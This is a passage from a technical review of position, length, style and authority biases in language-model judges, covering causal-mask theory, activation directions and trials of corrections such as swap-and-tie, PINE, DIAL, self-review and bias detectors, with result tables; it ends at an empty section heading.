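In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a causal mask shifts influence towards the start of the text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. The second token is now half first token, so when the last token draws on both in the next layer, it gets more of the first. The table shows what the last token consists of after several layers. In the three right-hand columns, each token also keeps half of its previous state in every layer.

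| Layers | First token | Second token | Last token | First, half kept | Second, half kept | Last, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 90% | 8% | 2% |

The proof holds even when attention weights are unequal. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so the first token always has some influence, and its share approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encodings counteract this. With ALiBi, the most influential token is about (number of layers)/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where m is the penalty per token of distance. For 32 layers and an m of 0.1, that is about 300 tokens, and doubling the layers doubles the distance.

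In real models, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which carry a token's previous state forward. The right-hand columns include these connections, and after two or three layers the first and last tokens there have more influence than the middle one. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same pattern from the network's structure alone.

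Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much of its input each layer keeps in real models, and used these estimates to predict every token's influence on the output. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. This is good evidence that a transformer's structure shapes which text it uses.

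It is much weaker evidence about which answer a judge will prefer. Greater influence can hurt an answer as well as help it, because the judge may detect more of its faults. The first tokens of a judging prompt also usually belong to the instructions, not to an answer.

Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight and report its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings became worst at finding items in the middle. The other training data did not produce this pattern.

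### Processing answers without an order

If order enters through the mask and the position encodings, changing both should remove its effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, did this with a method called PINE, which needs no extra training:

1. Within each answer, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens. But each answer can also draw on the whole of the other one.
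2. The model measures how much attention each answer attracts before position encodings apply, averaged over the answer's length.
3. It assigns new positions. When an answer draws on other text, it counts as the last answer. For tokens after both answers, including the verdict, the answer that attracts more attention counts as the nearer one.
4. It repeats this in every layer.

None of these steps uses the original order, so the output can't depend on it. The proof covers answers that keep their labels when reordered. It doesn't rule out a preference for a label, such as Claude-v1's preference for "Assistant A" in 2023.

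When the researchers summed the attention in step 2 instead of averaging it, length bias replaced position bias, presumably because longer answers have more tokens to receive attention.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
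| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But accuracy in random order should be about midway between the accuracies in the two fixed orders, and for four of these judges it is below both. Something other than order probably lowered those scores. Compared with the midpoint, Llama 3 8B gains 0.2 points instead of 8.1, while Qwen 2.5 72B still gains more than 6. Across all of RewardBench, the nine judges tested have a median gain over the midpoint of less than one point. PINE's clearer benefit is that the verdict no longer depends on the order.

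With PINE, judging a pair took about twice as long as usual, or roughly as long as running an ordinary judge in both orders. Accuracy fell on some of the harder chat and safety questions, partly because judges sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers. PINE also requires access to the model's internals.

Simply preventing the judge from relating the answers to each other as it read them worked much worse. With one such method, Llama 3 8B was right on only 56.5% of the reasoning questions. A judge apparently needs to relate the answers while reading them, but doing so also lets their order affect its judgment.

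### Why architecture is not enough

PINE shows how order affects the verdict, but not why a judge favours a particular slot. The architecture alone doesn't determine the slot, since GPT-5.4-mini's favoured slot changed with the task and DeepSeek-V3.1's changed when the source article was moved. The theory is consistent with these changes, because attention weights depend on the content, but it doesn't predict them.

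Results for models of different sizes fit the theory somewhat better. Larger models usually have more layers, which in theory should strengthen the preference for early text. In the PINE study, Qwen 1.5 4B was right 29.5% of the time when the correct answer came first and 76.6% when it came second, while the 110B version was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time, respectively. But larger models are also better judges and may have learned different biases in training, so depth may not be the cause.

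A causal mask isn't necessary for position bias. *One Bias After Another* found position bias in all the reward models it tested for it. Most favoured the first option, but the one built on DeBERTa, which has no causal mask, very strongly favoured the last.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the decision model Clef leaned towards the second slot, while Qwen3.8-27B, the model it was built on, leaned slightly towards the first. An architectural preference inherited from Qwen can't explain why the two models lean in opposite directions.

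Researchers have also found position signals in models' hidden states. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identified numbers in these states that rise or fall steadily with a token's position, and linked them to position bias when models looked up one of 50 stored values. In *One Bias After Another*, suppressing internal position signals reduced but did not eliminate the bias of many reward models. This suggests that the signals contribute to the bias, though the rest could come from signals the researchers did not find.

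### Directions inside three open judges

The causal mask doesn't obviously explain why a judge would prefer a cheerful tone or distrust an unpopular answer. Judges may learn such preferences from human ratings, but that doesn't explain how a cue changes a score inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Seven judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, so the study didn't test the effect of answer order.

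The researchers made favourable and unfavourable versions of answers to 4,500 questions, using seven kinds of cue: the name of a model, length, claimed approval, citations, tone, a note about revision and the author's identity. Unfavourable versions lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while most favourable versions had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B even lowered its scores by 0.46 points when an answer came with a note that most reviewers liked it.

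It is unclear whether the judges saw the question. According to the paper, each prompt combined a question and an answer, but the templates it prints contain only the answer. Without the question, a judge would have little to rely on besides such cues.

For three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B), the researchers compared hidden states just before the model gave its score, with and without a cue. The difference is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. They estimated it using only answers whose scores had changed by at least two points. The differences for a single cue varied, but in Llama five directions captured 83% to 89% of the variation.

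They then changed the hidden states directly:

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α adds the effect of the cue to an answer that doesn't contain it, and a negative α is meant to remove it from an answer that does. The table shows how far Llama's scores moved, in points, when the researchers added a direction to the hidden states of unaltered answers. It compares the cue's own direction with the directions of other cues and with random directions of the same size.

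| Unfavourable cue | Own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed low approval | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author described as, for example, an extremist | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Notes that citations are missing | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Note that the text is unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The random directions had little effect, so the results don't just come from disturbing the model. Subtracting a direction from altered answers closed 45% to 54% of the gap between the altered and original score distributions for the three cues tested, on answers that the researchers had not used to estimate the direction. It restored individual scores less well. After the correction for claimed low approval, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.67.

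These interventions show that changing the hidden states along such a direction is enough to change a score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may not normally use the same mechanism when it processes the cue.

Different biases may share part of a mechanism, since one cue's direction had about 40% to 45% as much effect on another cue's bias as that cue's own direction. The figure for missing citations may be too low, because the effect of 1.62 for that cue's own direction comes from a different estimation method. With the method used for the other cues, its own direction had an effect of only 0.84, not much more than the 0.71 from the other cues' directions.

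The shared part may be a general signal for "give a low score" rather than a bias mechanism. The researchers chose answers whose scores had fallen, so every direction could include this signal. Adding it would lower any score, whatever the original cue. They argue that the directions can't consist only of this signal, because each cue's own direction worked best for that cue. But the signal could still account for all the overlap. Estimating a direction from answers that deserve low scores and testing it the same way would help separate the two explanations.

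The hidden states also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of an unfavourable cue. On three benchmarks left out of training, a simple predictor using the hidden states ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, using only the text, did so about 62% of the time. The comparison gives the hidden-state predictor an advantage, because it was trained on the judge's past scores and GPT-4o-mini was not.

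### Evidence about closed models

Outside researchers normally can't inspect or change the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so they have to infer the causes of bias from behaviour. Changing only the prompt can show that a fixed preference for one slot isn't the whole cause, but it can't show whether the rest comes from the attention weights, the position signals or a habit learned in training.

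Findings from open models may not transfer either. Xu and colleagues aligned the hidden states of their three open judges and compared the directions for the same cue. The similarity was 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but a correction built for one judge would probably work less well on another.

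## Trials of corrections for answer order

The simplest correction is to tell the judge that order should not influence its verdict, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still advises. The eight decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* had a position bias despite such an instruction. The study did not test prompts without the instruction, so it may have helped a little. In the experiment on the order of score options, such an instruction hardly changed the bias.

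Evaluators therefore usually change how they collect and combine the verdicts. There are four main methods:

- random order, in which the judge sees each pair once, in an order chosen at random
- swap-and-tie, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders and an answer wins only if it wins both times
- averaged probabilities, in which the judge gives each answer a probability in both orders and the evaluator takes the average
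- a slot model, which estimates the judge's bonus for a slot and subtracts it

For long lists, evaluators can combine several shuffles, and for open models they can use order-free attention, both described earlier.

### Four methods applied to one pair

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by 0.4 and the judge adds a bonus of 1.0 to whichever answer comes first. These numbers are on the logit scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. With X first, its margin is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so the judge chooses X with probability 0.80. With Y first, X's margin is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the probability is 0.35. Without the bonus, the probability would be 0.60 in either order.

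| Method | Calls per pair | Result for X |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Wins if it comes first, loses if it comes second |
| Swap-and-tie | 2 | Tie |
| Averaged probabilities | 2 | (0.80 + 0.35)/2 = 0.58 |
| Slot model (averaged logits) | 2 | (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60 |

The first two rows assume that the judge always picks the answer it considers more probable.

Random order requires no extra computation and gives neither answer an advantage on average. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* draws a new random order for every call. With random order, though, the verdict on this pair depends entirely on which order is drawn, which is a problem if the verdict decides which answer goes into a training set. Random order can also hide a real difference between two systems. If every pair were like this one, X's system would win half the comparisons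 and look no better than Y's.

Swap-and-tie avoids naming the wrong winner here, but it discards the evidence that X is slightly better. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses the method, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. If the judge is strongly biased, few pairs may be left with a winner. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and swap-and-tie would turn all of them into ties.

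Averaging the probabilities keeps some of the evidence but moves the result closer to 0.5, in this case from 0.60 to 0.58. A larger bias moves it further. If the bonus were 4.6, enough for the first slot to win 99% of equal pairs, the average would be only 0.504. In this model the average still favours the better answer, so averaging shrinks a rating gap but does not reverse it.

Averaging over the two answer orders does not shrink all gaps by the same proportion. With a position bonus of 1.0, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.67 and a gap of 4 shrinks to 3.58, which is more than twice 1.67. *DIAL* notes that averaged probabilities therefore generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry strengths.

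Averaging the logits returns exactly 0.4, but only if the bonus is the same in both orders. If the first slot's bonus were 1.0 when X came first and 0.6 when Y did, the margins would be 1.4 and −0.2, and the estimate would be 0.6. Something like this could happen when a judge detects a flaw in one order but not the other.

Averaging logits also requires precise probabilities. With a bonus of 4.6, X's probabilities would be 0.993 and 0.015. A model that rounds to two decimals, as Jev does, would return 0.99 and 0.01, and X's advantage would disappear.

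### How much accuracy improves

A correction for order can only help on pairs where the verdict flips when the answers are swapped. If one answer in each pair is correct, a judge that sees the answers in random order already gets half of the flipped pairs right, so a correction can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested averaged probabilities on the 439 pairs from its swap test.

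| Decision model | Flip rate | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both averaged | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10% | 77.7% | 78.9% | +1.2 |
| Kev 4B | 19% | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 |
| Tev1 4B | 25% | 65.6% | 69.5% | +3.8 |
| Solar Decide | 25% | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.4 |
| D1 | 13% | 75.2% | 77.3% | +2.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8% | 74.9% | 75.2% | +0.2 |
| Clef | 14% | 75.2% | 77.0% | +1.8 |
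| Clef Flash | 19% | 64.9% | 67.2% | +2.3 |

Only Tev1's gain was statistically significant. Given its flip rate, the largest possible gain was about 12.5 points, so a gain of 3.8 means the average was right on roughly 65% of the flipped pairs. For Kev, the average was right on only about half of them, so removing the position bias didn't make its judgments more accurate.

Asking twice doubles the cost, but this may not matter for decision models, because the median one would still cost about an eighteenth as much as the median language model judge of 2026.

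In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) tested swap-and-tie on school essays from ASAP and essays by English learners from TOEFL11. Five judges compared pairs of essays, and a small neural network turned their verdicts into scores. The researchers measured the scores' agreement with human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | ASAP: flip rate | ASAP: change in agreement | TOEFL11: flip rate | TOEFL11: change in agreement |
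|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | +0.006 | 51.4% | +0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | +0.005 | 39.0% | +0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | +0.009 | 23.8% | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | −0.003 | 10.5% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | +0.004 | 17.0% | −0.003 |

Eight of the ten changes were smaller than 0.01, and three were negative. This is probably partly because the researchers sampled the pairs in random order, so neither slot's advantage could consistently favour the same essays. The comparison also favours swap-and-tie, because the corrected scores used two calls per pair. More comparisons generally improved the scores, so the second call might have helped more on a new pair, but Shibata and Miyamura did not test this.

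Swap-and-tie can lower accuracy. In Soumik's trial of several corrections, it reduced every judge's accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs by 3 to 13 points. Each of those pairs has a correct answer, so a tie can't be right. If ties count as errors, a judge whose verdict flips with answer order on 20% of pairs loses about 10 points compared with a single call. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, swap-and-tie helped some judges, mainly those that often changed their verdicts, but not others.

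A contradictory pair of verdicts may still contain useful evidence. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 8B compare answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and counted a tie as half correct. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the two final verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities from both orders and then picked the most likely verdict. The two methods give the same result when the verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts differed. The judge often gave its verdict a higher probability in the order in which it was right.

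Naming a winner on such pairs hides how uncertain the judge was. The mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265, whereas reporting the averaged preference as a number reduced it to 0.222. The accuracy gain was also much smaller for a stronger judge, GPT-4o, which gained less than one point on RewardBench with a prompt that didn't allow ties.

### An Equal option and written reflection

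Zarei and colleagues used their length-controlled summaries to test two prompt changes meant to give judges an alternative to falling back on position. One let the judge answer "Equal". The other, called reflection, had it analyse the summaries in writing before comparing them.

The judges compared each pair separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The researchers tried each change alone, both together and neither, with four judges and two prompt layouts. They counted a disagreement when the same slot won in both orders or when the judge answered "Equal" in only one order. The last column below shows how often the same summary won in both orders when the prompt included both changes.

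| Judge and layout | Neither | Equal only | Reflection only | Both | Same winner twice, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 73.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
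| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 40.3% | 35.6% | 45.1% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The changes together cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. The Equal option alone increased disagreement in two settings, and reflection alone increased it in three.

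Offering "Equal" as an option can change a judge's behaviour even if the judge almost never chooses it. In a simpler test with one overall verdict and no reflection, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first. Its disagreement still rose from 53% to 70% because it picked the first slot more often.

The last column of the table is as important as the fall in disagreement, because a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself but would be useless for choosing a summary. Zarei and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of comparisons on which the same summary wins in both orders. Much of the improvement came from judges answering "Equal" instead of choosing a summary. With both changes, the judge answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and coverage was only 9% to 29%. With reflection alone, coverage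 was 37% to 73%.

The judges could still be inconsistent when they picked a winner. With both changes and the summaries first, GPT-5-mini picked a winner in both orders on about 21% of comparisons, and its two verdicts contradicted each other in 37% of those cases. Without the Equal option, the contradiction rate was 34.5%. In the other seven settings, adding the option made the remaining choices more consistent.

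The study has no human ratings, so it can't show how often the judge was right to decline to choose, but this probably depends on the criterion. With both changes, median disagreement was 4% for fluency and 43% for informativeness, which requires the judge to decide which facts matter most. Fluent summaries may often deserve an "Equal", but the high disagreement on informativeness suggests that order still affected judgments about content.

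### Training on swapped pairs

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, criticise swap-and-tie as a compromise that doubles the number of calls to the judge without making it more reliable. They instead tried to train the judge to ignore order, so that one call would be enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on 3,500 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with swapped copies of the pairs. They swapped GPT-4's scores too, so the same answer remained the winner.

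The swapped copies raised the judge's consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share of pairs on which the judge chose whichever answer came first, in both orders, fell from 19.8% to 15.3%, so much of the bias remained. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

Some of this improvement may have come from training on more examples. With 10,000 ordinary examples and no swapped copies, the same model reached 78.3% consistency and 78.9% agreement. GPT-4 is also an imperfect teacher model, since its verdict changed on about 14% of the test pairs when the answer order changed.

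Zhu and colleagues also tried having the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends as a correction for position bias. The judge then picked the first slot in both answer orders on 15.1% of pairs, down from 19.8%, but picked the second slot in both orders on 10.6%, up from 6.7%. Its preference for the first slot shrank, but its overall consistency rose by only one percentage point.

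### Estimating the slot effect with fewer swaps

A slot model doesn't always need both orders of every pair. Suppose a judge compares three systems, with A before B, B before C, and C before A. If b is the bonus for the first slot, the three margins are

(A − B + b) + (B − C + b) + (C − A + b) = 3b

The differences in quality cancel out, which leaves only the bonus an answer gets for coming first. *DIAL* gives a general test for whether a set of comparisons allows this. A set fails if, for example, every system faces the same opponent and always comes first, because the effect of the bonus then can't be distinguished from that of a weak opponent. If each pair has its own unrelated quality gap, nothing cancels and the judge has to compare each pair in both orders.

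*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that order bias differs from judges' other biases because an evaluator can present the same two answers in both orders. Any correction for the other biases, it argues, depends on what the evaluator assumes.

*DIAL*, published in September 2026, combines a slot model with a small number of human votes:

1. It estimates a slot bonus for each judge, along with the judge's ratings of the systems.
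2. It finds the pattern of ratings that the judges share.
3. It uses human comparisons to turn that pattern into a prediction of human preferences.
4. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each option would predict human votes left out of the calculation.

The researchers collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three collections with human votes. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the answers in only 5% of the comparisons. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, and worse still when the researchers added eight artificial judges that voted by position alone. DIAL's predictions remained stable. This suggests that swapping a small share of pairs can be enough to estimate the position bonus, with far fewer than twice as many verdicts. An evaluator starting from scratch could avoid most of the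 problem by randomising the order.

On data from Chatbot Arena, ratings based on human votes alone needed 800 votes to give usable results for all 20 systems in every trial. DIAL produced rankings close to the human one with fewer votes. A simpler method, which adjusted a human ranking using the same corrected judge ratings, did almost as well wherever it could be used, and slightly better with 3,200 votes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining human votes with corrected verdicts, whatever the method.

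DIAL assumes that each judge has one fixed slot bonus throughout a benchmark, but some judges favour different slots on different tasks. Removing the slot effect leaves in place any other bias that the judges share. In DIAL's simplest version, the human votes set only one number, which can widen or narrow the gaps in the judges' shared ranking, or reverse it, but can't move one system on its own. If all the judges overrate systems that write long answers, those systems will keep their places unless the human votes can also change the ranking itself, as they can in the adaptive version.

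## Trials of corrections for length, style and authority

Judging two answers in both orders doesn't correct for length bias, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.4 on the logit scale, but Y is longer and the judge adds 1.0 for its length. X's margin is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 in either order, so Y wins twice and the verdict looks consistent. Swapping also leaves formatting, tone and citations unchanged. When Soumik required an answer to win in both orders, judges' preference for markdown changed by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

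Evaluators can instead change the answers, change the prompt, train a model to resist the cue, or adjust the finished verdicts.

### Rewriting the answers

Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries by setting a budget of 10% of the article's length. All but four of the 800 summaries reached this target within 100 attempts. The average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the control cut the share of decided pairs won by the longer summary from 74% to 57%.

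The correlation between length and verdict fell less, from 0.25 to 0.16. The gaps and correlations imply that the typical difference in length between two summaries shrank from roughly 54 words to 6. If each extra word had kept the same influence, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.03. Something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary, probably explains most of the remaining preference.

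Rewriting can also remove content. A summary cut from 130 words to 100 may lose a caveat or an important number, and the program checks only the word count. The number of revisions had almost no correlation with the strength of the judges' preferences, but that result does not show whether facts were lost. A length budget also means that the comparison measures how well each system writes at a fixed length. That suits summaries for a fixed space, but a leaderboard that ranks answers as users see them needs a different method, such as the regressions described earlier.

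Soumik recommends giving answers the same formatting before judging them, but did not test this. Removing asterisks and heading marks is easy, but flattening a table or a block of code can make an answer harder to follow. The judges' preference for markdown was strongest on technical questions, where this structure is most likely to help.

Standardising the style of answers may also leave most grading errors uncorrected. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested this on maths solutions by real students, which are less polished than those of language models. The researchers took 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 and gave exactly the right score on only two. Some scores might have improved on a second grading even without the rewriting, so style may explain even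 fewer of the errors than these figures suggest.

### Rubrics, reasoning and both orders combined

Soumik compared nine prompting strategies, including the plain prompt. The table shows how often five judges matched human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs under the main strategies. The rubric had judges score five criteria, and the reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis. The combined strategy used both in each answer order and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

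| Judge | Plain | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, a few gains could look significant by chance. The paper reports in some places that three gains remain significant after correction for this, and in others that two do. Its p-values support both counts because they come from different tests. In a regression, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant, as does Claude's gain from reasoning. In a simpler paired test, only the two gains from the combined strategy do.

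Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain may come from declaring more ties. People called 24% of these pairs ties, and the combined strategy raised Gemini's share from 4% to 16%. This can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude's share fell from 24% to 12%.

The combined strategy worked less well on LLMBar, where every pair has a correct answer. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%, and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%. Reasoning alone did not lower any judge's accuracy, and it raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

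The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points even though its style bias grew, with its markdown score rising from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.74. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini's to 0.60, which still left a strong preference for markdown.

Four of the five judges favored longer answers more with the combined strategy. Claude's length score rose from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28. These scores include the failed expansions, in which the longer answer was the original, so some of the increase may reflect better judgment.

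### Warnings and second looks

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two simpler changes. One was a warning that named the bias before the judge compared the answers. The other was a self-review, in which the judge checked its first verdict for that bias and then decided again.

The table shows accuracy for four of the seven biases, with 500 pairs for each. The wrong answer always had the attractive feature. In the length test, the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one was a full worked solution. In the confidence test, the correct answer also sounded unsure. The last column is for a separate bias detector, described below.

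| Feature of the wrong answer | Judge | Plain | Warning | Self-review | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Longer | GPT-OSS-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Longer | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Fake citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Fake citations | GPT-OSS-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
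| Fake citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Confident wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Confident wording | GPT-OSS-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Confident wording | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Professional formatting | GPT-OSS-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
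| Professional formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

Warnings helped most with citations. They lowered accuracy on formatting for all three judges, but only by two to four verdicts out of 500. Self-review improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was GPT-OSS-120b's consistency between answer orders, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

Claude initially misjudged 106 of the citation pairs. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-review corrected 28. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still classed its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

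The review prompt worked better when it named the bias, raising Claude's accuracy on the length pairs by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 points when it mentioned only "any systematic bias". A prompt that defined all seven biases without saying which one applied raised accuracy by 3.8 points, so evaluators may not need to know the relevant bias in advance.

These results show more correct verdicts, but not necessarily less bias. The fake citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol leaned towards rejecting answers with citations in the CALM rerun, and a warning could lead other judges to do the same. Yin and colleagues did not run tests with the fake citation on the correct answer, which would be needed to rule this out.

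### Judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 judges with reasoning mode on and off. The 4-billion-parameter judge kept about 91% of its verdicts with reasoning and 85% without it, averaged over six kinds of change to the prompt or answers. The table shows four of the six kinds of change.

| Change | Verdicts kept without reasoning | Verdicts kept with reasoning |
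|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant note, such as one about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Wrong answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Much of the improvement may come from less noise. The irrelevant note gives a rough baseline for verdict changes that have little to do with a particular bias. In the two question categories used for the length test, adding the note left 84.3% of verdicts unchanged when the judge did not use reasoning and 92.8% when it did. Lengthening the wrong answer changed 10.4 more verdicts per 100 than the note did without reasoning, and 9.4 more with reasoning. By this measure, reasoning made the judge more consistent but hardly reduced its sensitivity to length. The comparison is imperfect because the length test used only pairs with verifiable answers.

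Reasoning did reduce the effect of order, measured beyond the note's effect, from 5.8 points to 2.5. It also raised the judge's average accuracy by about 10.5 points using less than twice the computation, so it can be worthwhile even if some biases remain. These models are small, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges.

### Bias detectors and trained judges

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to look for bias in a judge's verdicts. It works as follows:

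1. The judge compares the answers.
2. The detector reads the question, answers and verdict, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased.
3. If the label is "biased", the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

To make training examples for a bias detector, the researchers counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right without a cue and wrong with it. A stronger model explained each case, and the researchers kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the right label. These explanations covered length, order, claimed majorities and emotional tone. Across eight judges, a detector with 8 billion parameters improved accuracy by 18.5% and consistency by 10.9% on average.

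The benefits did not transfer reliably to other biases. Yin and colleagues tested the detector on three new biases, and accuracy fell in five of nine cases. Performance also fell on answer order, which the detector had been trained on. Gemma 4 26B's consistency dropped from 83.7% to 60.4%.

The detector may have learned to object whenever a judge picked the longer answer, which would usually have been right because the correct answer in its training data on length was always the short one. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of shortcut by balancing a judge's training examples so that neither following nor avoiding a cue predicts the reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) gives a judge 100 worked examples per bias, then rewards it for picking the correct answer despite the cue. Both methods change the judge, so outside evaluators can't use them on most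 closed models.

### Calibrating finished verdicts

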